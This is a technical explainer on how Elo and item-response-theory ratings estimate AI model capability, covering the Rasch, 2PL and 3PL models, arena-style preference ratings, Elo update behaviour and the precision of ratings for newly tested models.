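# Elo and item-response ratings of AI capability, and the errors in a new model's first scores

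## Ability, difficulty and pass-fail results: the model behind the ratings

An item-based rating estimates an AI model's capability from which test questions or tasks it passed and how hard they were. The arithmetic comes from chess and educational testing. Chess organisations have used the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, since the 1960s to turn wins and losses into ratings. Over roughly the same decades, researchers in educational testing developed item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models for exam results. Both use a single curve that converts the gap between two numbers into a chance of success. In chess, each player has a number. When the curve is applied to a test, one number describes the test-taker, who can be a student or an AI model, and the other describes the question.

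### The table of results

Every evaluation of this kind produces a table in which each row is a model, each column is an item (one question or task), and each cell holds a pass or a fail, or is empty if nobody ran that model on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, notes that when the items are long tasks with tools, each row is a model plus its scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and retry. The rating then partly measures the scaffold.

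Empty cells are common, and they rarely fall at random. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming-contest problems, has a table of 72 models by 1,055 problems with 88.8% of the cells filled. Older models have results for 713 or 880 of the problems, and newer ones for all of them.

Gaps like these spoil the raw pass rate. Here is an invented case with three models and two sets of items:

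| | 200 easy items | 200 hard items | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 passes | not run | 75% |
| Model B | not run | 100 passes | 50% |
| Model C | 100 passes | 20 passes | 30% |

A's raw pass rate is 25 percentage points higher than B's, but B earned its 50% on a much harder test. C took both sets and passed half of the easy items but only a tenth of the hard ones. A fair comparison of A and B therefore requires a model of how ability and difficulty combine. The problem can also arise when the sets are less unequal. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how accuracy can shift when a model answers different random subsets of one benchmark.

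### The curve

IRT gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on one common scale. Nobody observes either number directly; both are inferences from the table. The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. It falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at the same distances below. Plotted against ability, the chance of passing is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The unit is called the logit because ability minus difficulty (θ − b) equals the logarithm of the odds of passing.

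We can use odds to compare A and B in the invented table if we assume that all the items within a set are equally difficult. On the easy items, the odds of a pass were 3 to 1 for A and even for C, so A is ln 3, or 1.1 logits, above C. On the hard items, the odds were even for B and 1 to 9 for C, so B is ln 9, or 2.2 logits, above C. B is therefore 1.1 logits above A. From the curve, we can also estimate that A would have passed about 25% of the hard items and B about 90% of the easy ones. Over the whole table, A would then have passed about 50% of the items and B about 70%.

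The comparison did not require knowing how difficult either set was. When two models answer the same item, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, a property that Rasch called specific objectivity. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, an earlier draft of the Stanford textbook, use this property to justify comparing models that answered different questions. Here, C made that comparison possible by linking the two sets.

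These ratings are justified only if the curve fits the data. A model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding will outrank a rival on some items and trail it on others, and no single θ can reproduce that pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem across eight safety benchmarks, where one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and three together explained 77%. AI evaluators can check the fit in a way that school examiners can't, because a model with no memory between sessions can answer the same question fifty times independently, while a pupil would remember it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, the companion chapter on theory, points out that this makes the chance of a pass directly measurable, so evaluators can test whether ability and difficulty combine as the formula requires.

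### Discrimination and guessing

Rasch's formula makes every item equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2 and 62% of the time if a is 0.5. A model one unit below the difficulty passes 12% and 38% of the time, respectively. A pass is therefore decent evidence of ability when a is 2, but weak evidence when a is 0.5.

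The choice between the two formulas determines whether a plain pass count is enough to measure ability. Under Rasch, if several models take the same items, the number of passes captures all the information about ability in the results, and it doesn't matter which items a model passed. Under the 2PL it does matter, and the right summary is a count that weights each pass by the item's discrimination. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy on a shared test and treats the ranking as a measure of ability is therefore implicitly assuming Rasch. Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that this assumption is poor for AI safety tests. The discriminations they fitted, using up to 192 language models, varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

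Rasch's followers reply that an item with an odd slope is a bad item and should be discarded. They have a point about units, because under the 2PL a one-unit gap in θ corresponds to a different number of logits on each item. The unit is therefore a convention, usually one standard deviation of ability among the models in the sample. But discarding items until the slopes match throws away information about which items are useful.

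Multiple-choice items need one more term, since a model that knows nothing still picks the right option sometimes. The three-parameter model (3PL) puts a floor, c, under the curve:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then passes 62.5% of the time, so difficulty marks the fifty-fifty point only when guessing is ignored. Adding c improved the fit on only one of the eight safety benchmarks by one standard criterion, and on none by a stricter one.

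### Chess points and logits

A chess rating uses the same curve with different constants. With R for a rating:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_item − R_model) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of a pass, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. According to *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems* (Pelanek, 2016), the base of 10 and the 400 have no effect on the principle and are kept for compatibility with the chess ratings that came before Elo's. Solving 10^(x/400) = e^y for x converts y logits to x points, so one logit is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things that AI models have designed, publishes its ratings as 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ. In the invented table, B's lead of 1.1 logits over A is about 190 points.

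The conversion is exact for the Rasch model, but in a 2PL model one unit of θ equals 174 Elo points only on items with a discrimination of 1.

The 1000 in that formula is arbitrary. The curve depends only on the gap between a model's rating and an item's, so adding 500 to every rating leaves each predicted pass rate unchanged. Whoever builds a scale must therefore choose a reference point, and the choices vary. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, gives 1000 to whichever model comes first in alphabetical order. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, at one time fixed an open model called Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reset that model's rating to 0 in a reanalysis, which did not affect the ranking.

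The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, so a model at 1600 is not "twice as strong" as one at 800, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Ratings from two systems can be compared only if the systems have some models or items in common. A safety rule such as "act when a model reaches 1500" is meaningless until someone specifies which items have a difficulty of 1500.

### Rated against items or against rivals

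Most people who have seen an Elo number for a chatbot saw it on Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena. There the opponent is another model. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The formula behind the leaderboard is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

This is the Rasch formula with a rival's strength in place of the item's difficulty. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena first used Elo, which adjusts ratings after each battle, and later switched to Bradley-Terry, fitting all the votes at once. Arena switched because Elo scores depended heavily on the order of the battles, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026).

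The two kinds of rating share the same algebra but mean very different things. An item rating means that the model will pass about half of the items at that level, whereas an Arena rating reflects which of the models on offer voters prefer. In the Arena standings for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503. That 24-point gap implies that voters would pick the Google model about 53% of the time. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates models by having them play games against each other, puts the same two models 333 points apart at chess, which implies an expected score of about 87% for the higher-rated one. Neither figure shows whether either model could carry out a particular dangerous task.

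Votes also depart somewhat from the Bradley-Terry curve. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that those between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the curve predicts, apparently because near-copies differ in only a few details and voters judge on those. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, but the uncorrected odds between a new release and its predecessor, the comparison a developer most wants, were wrong.

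### From chess opponents to test items

The idea of treating questions as opponents came from education. Online practice systems had many pupils and many exercises of unknown difficulty, and their developers wanted to estimate both ability and difficulty without a large pretest. A simple rule can do this by treating each answer as a match between pupil and exercise and updating both ratings after every result. Math Garden, a system for practising arithmetic, worked this way by 2011, and Pelanek's survey describes another system for geography facts. *Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) describes standard Elo in this setting as a way of estimating a Rasch model whose parameters change over time. This differs in purpose from the usual exam model, which assumes that ability stays constant during the test.

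Machine-learning researchers began applying IRT to their own datasets around 2016, at first to study the items and later to shorten expensive benchmarks. The full chess analogy came with *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which rated models and test cases together on six datasets covering vision, language and action, with 7 to 20 models or humans on each. Every match was between a model or human and a test case. All ratings started at the same value, and failing an easy case lowered a model's rating more than failing a hard one.

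An item needs a rating before it can serve as an opponent, and evaluators can assign one in several ways. They can time skilled people on a task and count longer tasks as harder. They can also borrow ratings from human contests. Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, rates its problems on the same scale as its contestants, and *OpenDeepThink* (2026) used those ratings with the 400-point formula to place an AI system among human programmers. Expert judgement takes less work, and GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, uses it to sort tasks into three levels of difficulty. All of these methods measure difficulty for people. If a task is tedious for a person but trivial for a machine, its rating will be too high and a model that passes it will get too much credit.

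The remaining common method is to run a few dozen or a few hundred existing models on the items and estimate each item's difficulty from which models passed, a step called calibration. This measures difficulty for AI models, which is what a rating needs, but the sample is small. Human exams are often calibrated on thousands of test-takers, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item values estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a newer method that estimates difficulty from the items themselves, without test-takers.

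### Cold start

Designers of recommender systems use the term "cold start" for a customer with no history or a film that nobody has rated, as in *Addressing the Item Cold-start Problem by Attribute-driven Active Learning* (2018). In AI evaluation, a model is in cold start while it has so few results that its rating still reflects its starting value, and an item is in cold start while so few models have attempted it that its difficulty is still largely a guess. A whole item bank can also be in cold start. In *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study a new testing system with no calibrated items and few responses coming in.

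Sun and colleagues list "efficient placement" among the attractions of rating systems, meaning that a newcomer needs only a few matches. This is plausible when the opponents' ratings are accurate. At the frontier of AI they often are not, because a developer whose new model passes most of the old test items will write harder ones, which have no results until the new model attempts them. If the model passes one of these items, the model may be strong or the item may be easier than it looked, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

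### What safety batteries test

Safety-related test batteries do not all measure the same kind of thing, and calling it all "ability" hides the difference. In IRT, ability (θ) is whatever makes a pass more likely, so its meaning depends on what the scorer counts as a pass.

| Battery | Items | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 40 | Completing a hacking exercise and retrieving a hidden string |
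| WMDP | 3,668 | Choosing the right answer about biological, chemical or cyber hazards |
| HarmBench | 400 | Refusing a harmful request |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful |

A high rating is worrying on CyBench and WMDP, which test what a model knows or can do, but reassuring on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, which test how it responds to requests. A model can refuse every request on HarmBench and still have the skills that CyBench tests. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that scored high on HarmBench tended to score low on OR-Bench-Hard.

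Benchmarks like CyBench and WMDP test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, but few of their results are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory has CyBench results for eight models. For WMDP, which tests knowledge as a proxy for misuse risk, it has the questions but no results for individual models. Anyone who wants to place a new model on either scale first has to collect most of the missing results.

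## How an Elo rating is updated after each item

Suppose an evaluator is collecting those results for a new model, on items whose difficulties are already known. Elo processes them one at a time. Before each item, the evaluator uses the 400-point formula to work out P, the chance that a model with the current rating will pass. The model attempts the item and gets a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. The evaluator then adjusts the rating:

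new rating = old rating + K × (result − P)

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual result and the formula's prediction. K, the step size, is the most that a single result can move the rating. If K is 32, a pass on an item rated the same as the model adds 16 points. On an item rated 400 points below the model, the formula gives a 91% chance of a pass, so a pass adds only 3 points and a fail subtracts 29.

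In chess and in the practice systems that Pelanek surveyed, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a graded item bank, the evaluator can hold the items' difficulties fixed and update only the model's rating.

### Why the surprise is the right thing to multiply

The rule looks like common sense, and for decades most of its users treated it as no more than that. It also has a derivation. Write y for the result, and work in logits. The log-likelihood of one result is the logarithm of the probability that the Rasch model gave to what actually happened:

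ℓ(θ) = y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

An ability estimate is good if it makes this number high. To see which way to move θ, take the slope. Under the Rasch model P rises with θ at the rate P(1 − P), so

dℓ/dθ = y(1 − P) − (1 − y)P = y − P

The slope of the latest result's log-likelihood equals the surprise, so each Elo update is one small step up that slope. Machine-learning researchers call this procedure stochastic gradient ascent (or descent, if they flip the sign) and use it to train neural networks.

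K sets the step size of each rating update. One logit is 174 Elo points, so a K of 32 is 0.18 logits. The education studies that Pelanek cites used a K of 0.4 logits, or about 70 points.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that the rule matches the gradient exactly only for the logistic curve. Arpad Elo originally used the normal curve, so his update only approximated a likelihood step, though the difference matters little in practice. Unequal discrimination between items is more relevant to AI tests. Under the 2PL, the gradient becomes a(y − P), where a is the item's discrimination, so using a single K for every item gives too much weight to low-discrimination items and too little to high-discrimination ones.

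The slope of the likelihood at the current rating shows whether to raise or lower the rating, but not how far it is from the one that best fits the results. The evaluator guesses that distance by choosing K before seeing any results.

### Three items, worked through

A new model starts at 1500 with K = 32. It passes an item of difficulty 1500, fails one of 1700 and passes one of 1600.

| Item | Rating before | Chance of a pass | Result | Change | Rating after |
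|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1500 | 50% | pass | +16 | 1516 |
| 1700 | 1516 | 26% | fail | −8 | 1508 |
| 1600 | 1508 | 37% | pass | +20 | 1528 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the rating that makes the same three results most probable. At that rating, the three slopes sum to zero, which means the expected number of passes equals the actual number, two. At a rating of 1727, the chances of passing the three items are 79%, 54% and 67%, which add up to two expected passes. The estimate is therefore about 1727, roughly 200 points above the Elo rating.

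Both numbers come from the same curve and the same data. They differ because the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't use the starting value, while three Elo updates with K = 32 can move a rating at most 96 points from it. Here the model passed about 0.9 more items than expected for a 1500-rated model, so its Elo rating rose by about 29 points (0.9 × 32).

Repeating the Elo update over the same three results would close most of the gap. The rating would reach about 1670 after ten rounds and then slowly approach 1727. Pelanek points out that Elo differs from the usual form of stochastic gradient descent mainly in going through the data once instead of several times.

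The standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, 1727, is 174 divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. For these three items the sum is 0.64, so the standard error is about 218 points and a 95% interval runs from roughly 1300 to 2150. The Elo rating of 1528 is well inside that interval, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that 1727 is the model's true level or that 1528 is a mistake. Three results are too few to measure the model's ability precisely. The standard error makes this clear, but the Elo update gives only the rating, which is still mostly the 1500 the evaluator put in.

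The order of the items also matters, but only slightly at this step size. If the model takes the items in reverse, its rating goes from 1500 to 1520, then 1512, and ends at 1527.5 instead of 1527.9. Over all six orders, the final rating ranges from 1526.6 to 1528.8. It is highest when the fail comes first, because a fail subtracts fewer points at a lower rating and the later passes then add more. Doubling K to 64 widens the range from about 2 points to about 9.

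Some sensitivity to the order of games is useful in rating chess players, because their form changes and recent games are better evidence than old ones. The ability of a language model with fixed weights does not change, and *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, gives this as its reason for replacing the running update with a maximum-likelihood fit.

### Multiple choice

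Without a correction for guessing, Elo overrates weak models on multiple-choice items. If a model guesses at random among four options on items of difficulty 1500, its rating will settle around 1309, where the formula predicts a 25% pass rate.

Pelanek's remedy is to leave the update alone and add the 3PL's guessing floor to the prediction, set at 1/k for an item with k options. If Q is the chance of a pass under the Rasch formula, then

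P = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × Q

Blind guessing is much less likely to succeed when a question asks for every correct option instead of just one. In *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System*, Kandemir, Vie and colleagues (2024) studied a training platform for French medical students that had both types of question. For questions that ask for every correct option, they set the guessing chance to one over the number of non-empty selections, which is 1 in 31 for five options.

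This correction stops the rating from drifting upwards, but it is no longer an exact gradient step. The general formula in Antal (2013), in *On the Use of Elo Rating for Adaptive Assessment*, gives the exact slope, which in this case works out as (y − P) × Q/P. The extra factor, Q/P, is the share of passes that come from ability and not from luck. It makes a large difference on hard items. Take a four-option item 400 points above the model's rating, again with K = 32:

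| Rule | Change after a pass | Change after a fail | Average change if the rating is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +29 | −3 | +7 |
| Corrected prediction only | +22 | −10 | 0 |
| Exact gradient | +6 | −3 | 0 |

Most passes on a multiple-choice item this hard are lucky guesses, so the exact gradient raises the rating only slightly for them. The simpler rule, which corrects only the prediction, gets the average right, but it still raises the rating by 22 points for a pass that was probably a guess, and the rating then loses the gain over the next few fails. An evaluator who uses the simpler rule on a hard multiple-choice test should expect a noisier rating.

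### Partial credit

Many agent tasks have checkpoints, and a model may reach two of four. The usual way to score partial success is to allow results between 0 and 1, as chess does when it scores a draw as 0.5, and leave the rest of the update unchanged. The score can also include other quantities, such as response time. In Math Garden, the arithmetic system, fast answers scored higher than slow ones if they were right and lower if they were wrong.

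Szczecinski found that such an update fits a statistical model only if the credit levels are evenly spaced, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, or 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The update then treats a task with four checkpoints as four equally difficult, independent pass-fail items. Real checkpoints are seldom like that. For example, an agent that can't get into a server at the first checkpoint will never reach the second, so the four results carry less information than four independent items would.

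If an evaluator gives 0.1 for a promising start and 1 for a finished task, the Elo update doesn't correspond to any probability model. The resulting ratings may still rank models sensibly, but a rating of 1600 no longer implies a particular chance of finishing a task rated 1600.

### Fitting all the results at once

Evaluators of AI models normally have every result on record, so they can skip the running update and use a batch fit, which finds the rating that best fits all the results together. A batch fit doesn't depend on the order of the items, and as *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes, it doesn't require choosing K in advance. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ranks models by researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, followed Arena in choosing a Bradley-Terry fit over order-sensitive Elo.

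Maximum likelihood alone gives an infinite rating to a model that passes every item. The standard remedy is to add a prior, a distribution of ability assumed before seeing any results, and choose the rating that maximizes the prior times the likelihood. This rating is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Ratings of language models against programming problems from Codeforces, the competition site, often work like this. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, treat each model as a contestant and each problem's official rating as its difficulty, and choose the R that maximises

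Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)] − (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum over the problems is the log-likelihood from before. The last term is the prior, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which lowers the total for ratings far from μ. The standard error comes from the curvature at the peak, and a sharper peak gives a smaller error.

In the three-item example, a prior with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 500 points gives a MAP rating of about 1691. A standard deviation of 200 gives 1608. Matching Elo's 1528 would require a standard deviation of about 78 points, which would mean being nearly certain of an untested model's rating.

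Zheng and colleagues found a case where the fitted ratings reversed the order of the raw pass rates. OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed 75% of the problems that called for the "two pointers" technique, which had an average difficulty of 1777. It passed 37% of the problems that called for a segment tree, a data structure, and these had an average difficulty of 2629. Its fitted rating was 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees.

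*OpenDeepThink* applied the same method to 73 Codeforces problems, with a prior mean of 3100 and a standard deviation of 500. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 20 attempts at each problem, received a rating of 2851, with a 95% interval from 2716 to 2974. When a selection procedure generated many candidate solutions and submitted only the best one, the rating rose to 3256, but with only one result per problem, the interval widened to 3049 to 3655. A batch fit on dozens of items can thus leave hundreds of points of uncertainty, though its output shows that uncertainty and Elo's does not.

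Ratings from different problem sets may not be comparable, even on a shared difficulty scale. Using one formula and one difficulty scale, *LiveCodeBench Pro* rated o4-mini-high at 2235 on educational contests and 1840 on contests open to all levels. Some of that gap is probably sampling error, but most of the other models also did worse on the open contests, which need more original insight. *OpenDeepThink* compares only gains across benchmarks, because the mix of problems differs. Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), who rated six models on 81 problems in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, say that a shared scale does make ratings from different problem sets comparable.

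A "Codeforces Elo" can also be a batch fit to contest ranks instead of passes. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the rating that best explains the model's finishing position among human contestants. Those ranks depend on penalties for wrong submissions, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Elo Lies* that submitting the same solutions in a different order could change such a rating by up to 394 points. This order effect comes from the contest's scoring rules and is unrelated to the fraction of a point in the three-item example.

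### How close one pass comes

Over a long enough record, a single pass of Elo can do nearly as well as a batch fit. Pelanek tested this in 2016 with simulated students whose true abilities he knew. He drew the students' abilities and the difficulties of 150 items from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one logit, then generated answers with the Rasch formula. Each student answered between 10 and 100 items, which the system chose at random, by closeness to the student's ability, or by mixtures of the two methods.

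He compared three ways to recover the difficulties: the proportion of correct answers, Elo, and joint maximum likelihood, a batch method that estimates all abilities and difficulties together. When items were chosen at random, all three did about equally well. With adaptive selection, the proportion correct was poor and didn't improve as more students arrived, because everyone got items matched to their level. Elo remained almost as good as joint maximum likelihood. The results for student ability were similar. Once the difficulties were well estimated, ten answers were enough for a correlation of 0.8 between a new student's estimated and true ability.

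The correlation of 0.8 is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over to a fixed K of 32, because Pelanek's Elo used a step size that started large and shrank with each answer, with settings tuned to the simulation. A correlation also measures whether students come out in the right order, so it would be unchanged if every new student's estimate were 100 points too low. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a typical student's estimate would be off by around 0.6 logits, or 100 Elo points, given the spread of abilities in the simulation.

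Antal's simulation is closer to the situation of a new model on a graded bank, because it held the item difficulties fixed. Antal gave 1,000 simulated examinees adaptive tests from a bank of 200 items with difficulties between −3 and 3. Each examinee's ability was computed twice from the same answers, once with Elo at a constant K of 0.4 and once with a standard IRT estimate that used all the answers so far. The two estimates differed by an average of 0.68 units after 10 items and 0.18 after 30. Antal concluded that the Elo version needs at least 30 items and suits practice systems, where test length matters less.

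Pelanek similarly considers Elo suitable for adaptive practice and low-stakes testing, but warns that, unlike a well-calibrated IRT model, it provides no statistical guarantees on the estimated skills.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that even with a constant K, each player's average predicted win rate converges to the player's actual win rate, whatever the sequence of opponents. Each update changes the rating by K times the difference between the actual and predicted results, so the sum of these differences equals the rating's total change divided by K. If a model's rating is within 320 points of its starting value after 1,000 items at K = 32, its average predicted win rate is within one percentage point of its actual win rate. This guarantee applies only to the average of the predictions made along the way. It does not limit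 the rating's error on any given day, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

### When a running update is still worth using

Elo makes sense when results keep arriving and refitting a model after each one would be too slow or complicated. The French medical platform logged 26.8 million attempts by 8,616 students on 357,317 questions in six months. Kandemir and colleagues found that Elo predicted the students' mock-exam results about as accurately as logistic regression, a batch method. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that with randomly drawn pairings, Elo learns the true ratings at a rate competitive with the best known methods.

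Elo also makes sense when the model being rated changes. A developer might test a model repeatedly during training, or a company might update the model behind a product without announcing it. A batch fit would average the old version with the new one, while Elo gradually gives the old results less weight.

Neither reason applies to a finished model with a few hundred stored results on items of known difficulty. The only unknown in the batch fit is the model's rating, which a laptop can re-estimate almost instantly after every item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a Bradley-Terry fit whenever the full history is available.

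The same guide describes how to get a confidence interval for an Elo rating by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the record, recomputing the rating from scratch on each, and reporting the middle 95%. The interval reflects the effects of order and of luck in the results, but not the effect of the starting value, because every resample begins from the same number. In the three-item example, even a resample of three passes on the 1600 item ends at 1559, so the interval would be misleadingly narrow and exclude the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1727.

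## How fast the rating converges and how precise it can become

An Elo rating has two sources of error. The first is the starting value, whose influence fades as the model takes more items. The second is luck in the latest results, which keeps the rating fluctuating as long as K stays constant, however many items the model takes. An evaluator can use the sizes of these errors to work out how many items a new model needs before its rating means much, and how far to trust the rating after that.

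### Decay and jitter near the true ability

Both errors follow from the update rule. Work in logits and let e be the rating's error, meaning the rating minus the model's true ability. Write p for the model's real chance of passing the next item and P for the chance that the formula predicts from the rating. When e is small, the curve is almost straight over that distance, so P ≈ p + p(1 − p)e. Putting this into the update gives

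new e = (1 − K·p(1 − p)) × old e + K × (result − p)

The term before the plus sign is the old error, slightly reduced, and the term after it is luck, with mean zero and variance K²·p(1 − p).

If the items match the model's ability, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. With K = 0.4 logits, the value from the education studies, each item removes 10% of the remaining starting error. Half of the starting error is gone after 6.6 items, and about 4% is left after 30.

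Luck builds up differently, because every item removes a little of the old luck and adds some more. The two balance when the variance V satisfies

V = (1 − K·p(1 − p))² × V + K²·p(1 − p)

which gives V = K / (2 − K·p(1 − p)), or roughly K/2. With K = 0.4 and matched items, V is 0.21, so the lasting standard deviation is 0.46 logits, or 80 Elo points.

A batch maximum-likelihood estimate from n matched items has a variance of 4/n, which keeps falling as n grows. The Elo rating's variance levels off at the value the batch estimate reaches when n = 8/K − 1. For K = 0.4 that is 19 items, so the Elo rating never becomes more precise than a batch estimate from 19 items, even after the model has taken hundreds. The variance levels off because each update multiplies the weight of every earlier result by 0.9, so the rating loses old evidence at the same rate as it loses the starting value. After 500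 matched items, the batch estimate has a standard error of about 16 points, and the Elo rating has one of about 80.

The same formulas give these figures for step sizes in Elo points:

| K | Items to halve the starting error | Lasting standard deviation | Matched items a batch fit needs to equal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 37 points | 86 |
| 32 | 15 | 53 points | 42 |
| 64 | 7 | 76 points | 21 |

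Halving K doubles the time a rating takes to converge but reduces its random fluctuation by only about 30%. Designers can soften this trade-off by varying K. For example, *Balancing stability and flexibility* (Vermeiren, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) raises K while a rating shows a trend.

Szczecinski gives the same approximations for players who meet each other, and checked them in 200 simulations of 30 players. For an average K of 20, the formula predicted a lasting standard deviation of 42 points, which matched the simulations. For K = 60, it predicted 72 points and the simulations produced 76, so the formula slightly underestimates the spread when steps are large. As a rule of thumb, he treats ratings as converged after two to three time constants, where one time constant is 4/K matches with K in logits. That means 70 to 104 matches at K = 20, and 23 to 35 at K = 60. About 5% to 13% of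 the starting error still remains at that point, which is 10 to 27 points if the model started 200 points off.

### Gaps between two ratings

Jitter matters more when an evaluator compares two models, because both ratings have it. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a gap of √(174K) points, or 75 points for K = 32, gives an 84% chance that the higher-rated model is better. Szczecinski points out that neighbours in the top 20 of the world chess federation's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart, so you can't tell from the list who is best.

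Jitter also makes rating gaps look larger than they are, since a player with a very high rating is usually both strong and lucky. In the simulation with K = 60, dividing every gap by about 1.45 gave the best predictions. A player with a 200-point lead, which should mean a 76% chance of winning, had about a 69% chance. The correction depends on how widely the players' true abilities vary. Here their standard deviation was only about 120 points, so jitter made up a large share of the differences between ratings.

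Ratings that have not yet converged have the opposite fault. If every player starts at the same rating, the early gaps between ratings are too small, so favourites win more often than the ratings predict. Szczecinski uses this to test for convergence, estimating how strongly results depend on the rating gaps. He applied the test to six years of the FIFA men's football ranking and found that most national teams' ratings had not converged.

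### A strong model on easy items

The half-life of 6.6 items applies when the model passes about half of the items it takes. On easier items, p(1 − p) is smaller, so the starting error fades more slowly. With K still at 0.4, the half-life is 21 items if the model passes 91% of them, and 175 items if it passes 99%.

The extreme case is a model that passes everything. Suppose its rating starts at 0, every item has a difficulty of 0, and K is 0.4. Each pass adds K / (1 + e^θ), where θ here is the current rating, so the steps shrink as the rating climbs:

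| Passes in a row | Rating in logits | Points above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 230 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 510 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 1,040 |

The rating grows roughly as ln(K × passes), so doubling the number of passes adds about 0.7 logits, or 120 points. At a rating of 3.6, a pass adds 0.011 logits and a failure subtracts 0.39. Each pass adds slightly more at the lower rating, but the model still needs about 30 passes to recover from one failure.

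The slow climb is only partly due to Elo. Fifty passes on easy items are strong evidence that the model's ability is well above their difficulty, but they give almost no evidence of how far above. A model with an ability below 2.8 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 50, and for 100 items the limit is 3.5. Every ability above the limit fits the results well. With K = 0.4, the Elo rating happens to be just above these limits, so it is closer to a cautious lower bound than to a best guess. This depends on the step size, and with K = 32 points the rating after 50 passes would be only 2.1. A better estimator would report the uncertainty, but reducing it by much would require harder items.

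The rating's movements don't show this. On easy items, chance affects each update less, but the pull towards the true ability is also weaker, so the rating's fluctuations stay about the same size or shrink slightly. Bolsinova and colleagues found in simulations with randomly chosen items that learners whose ability was far from the average difficulty had the steadiest ratings. In IRT, those learners have the largest standard errors, so an evaluator who treats a steady rating as a precise one will be most confident in the ratings with the weakest evidence.

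### What theorists have proved about the long run

The formulas for decay and jitter depend on a straight-line approximation. Two papers prove results without that approximation, for players who compete against each other and whose true abilities never change.

*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026) assumes that every pair of players is equally likely to meet, that the expected result follows the rating curve exactly, and that the winner gains what the loser loses. K can take any value up to about 700 Elo points, far above any value in use. Under these conditions the ratings keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution converges exponentially fast to a single stationary distribution, which describes how they vary in the long run. The starting ratings don't affect this stationary distribution, but they do affect how long convergence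 takes. One result can move a rating by at most K, so a rating that starts very far from its long-run range needs a number of matches proportional to the distance.

For small K, the average distance between the ratings and the true abilities is provably at most a constant times √K, which agrees with a variance of K/2. Halving the random fluctuation in the ratings therefore requires cutting K to a quarter, which makes the starting error take four times as long to fade.

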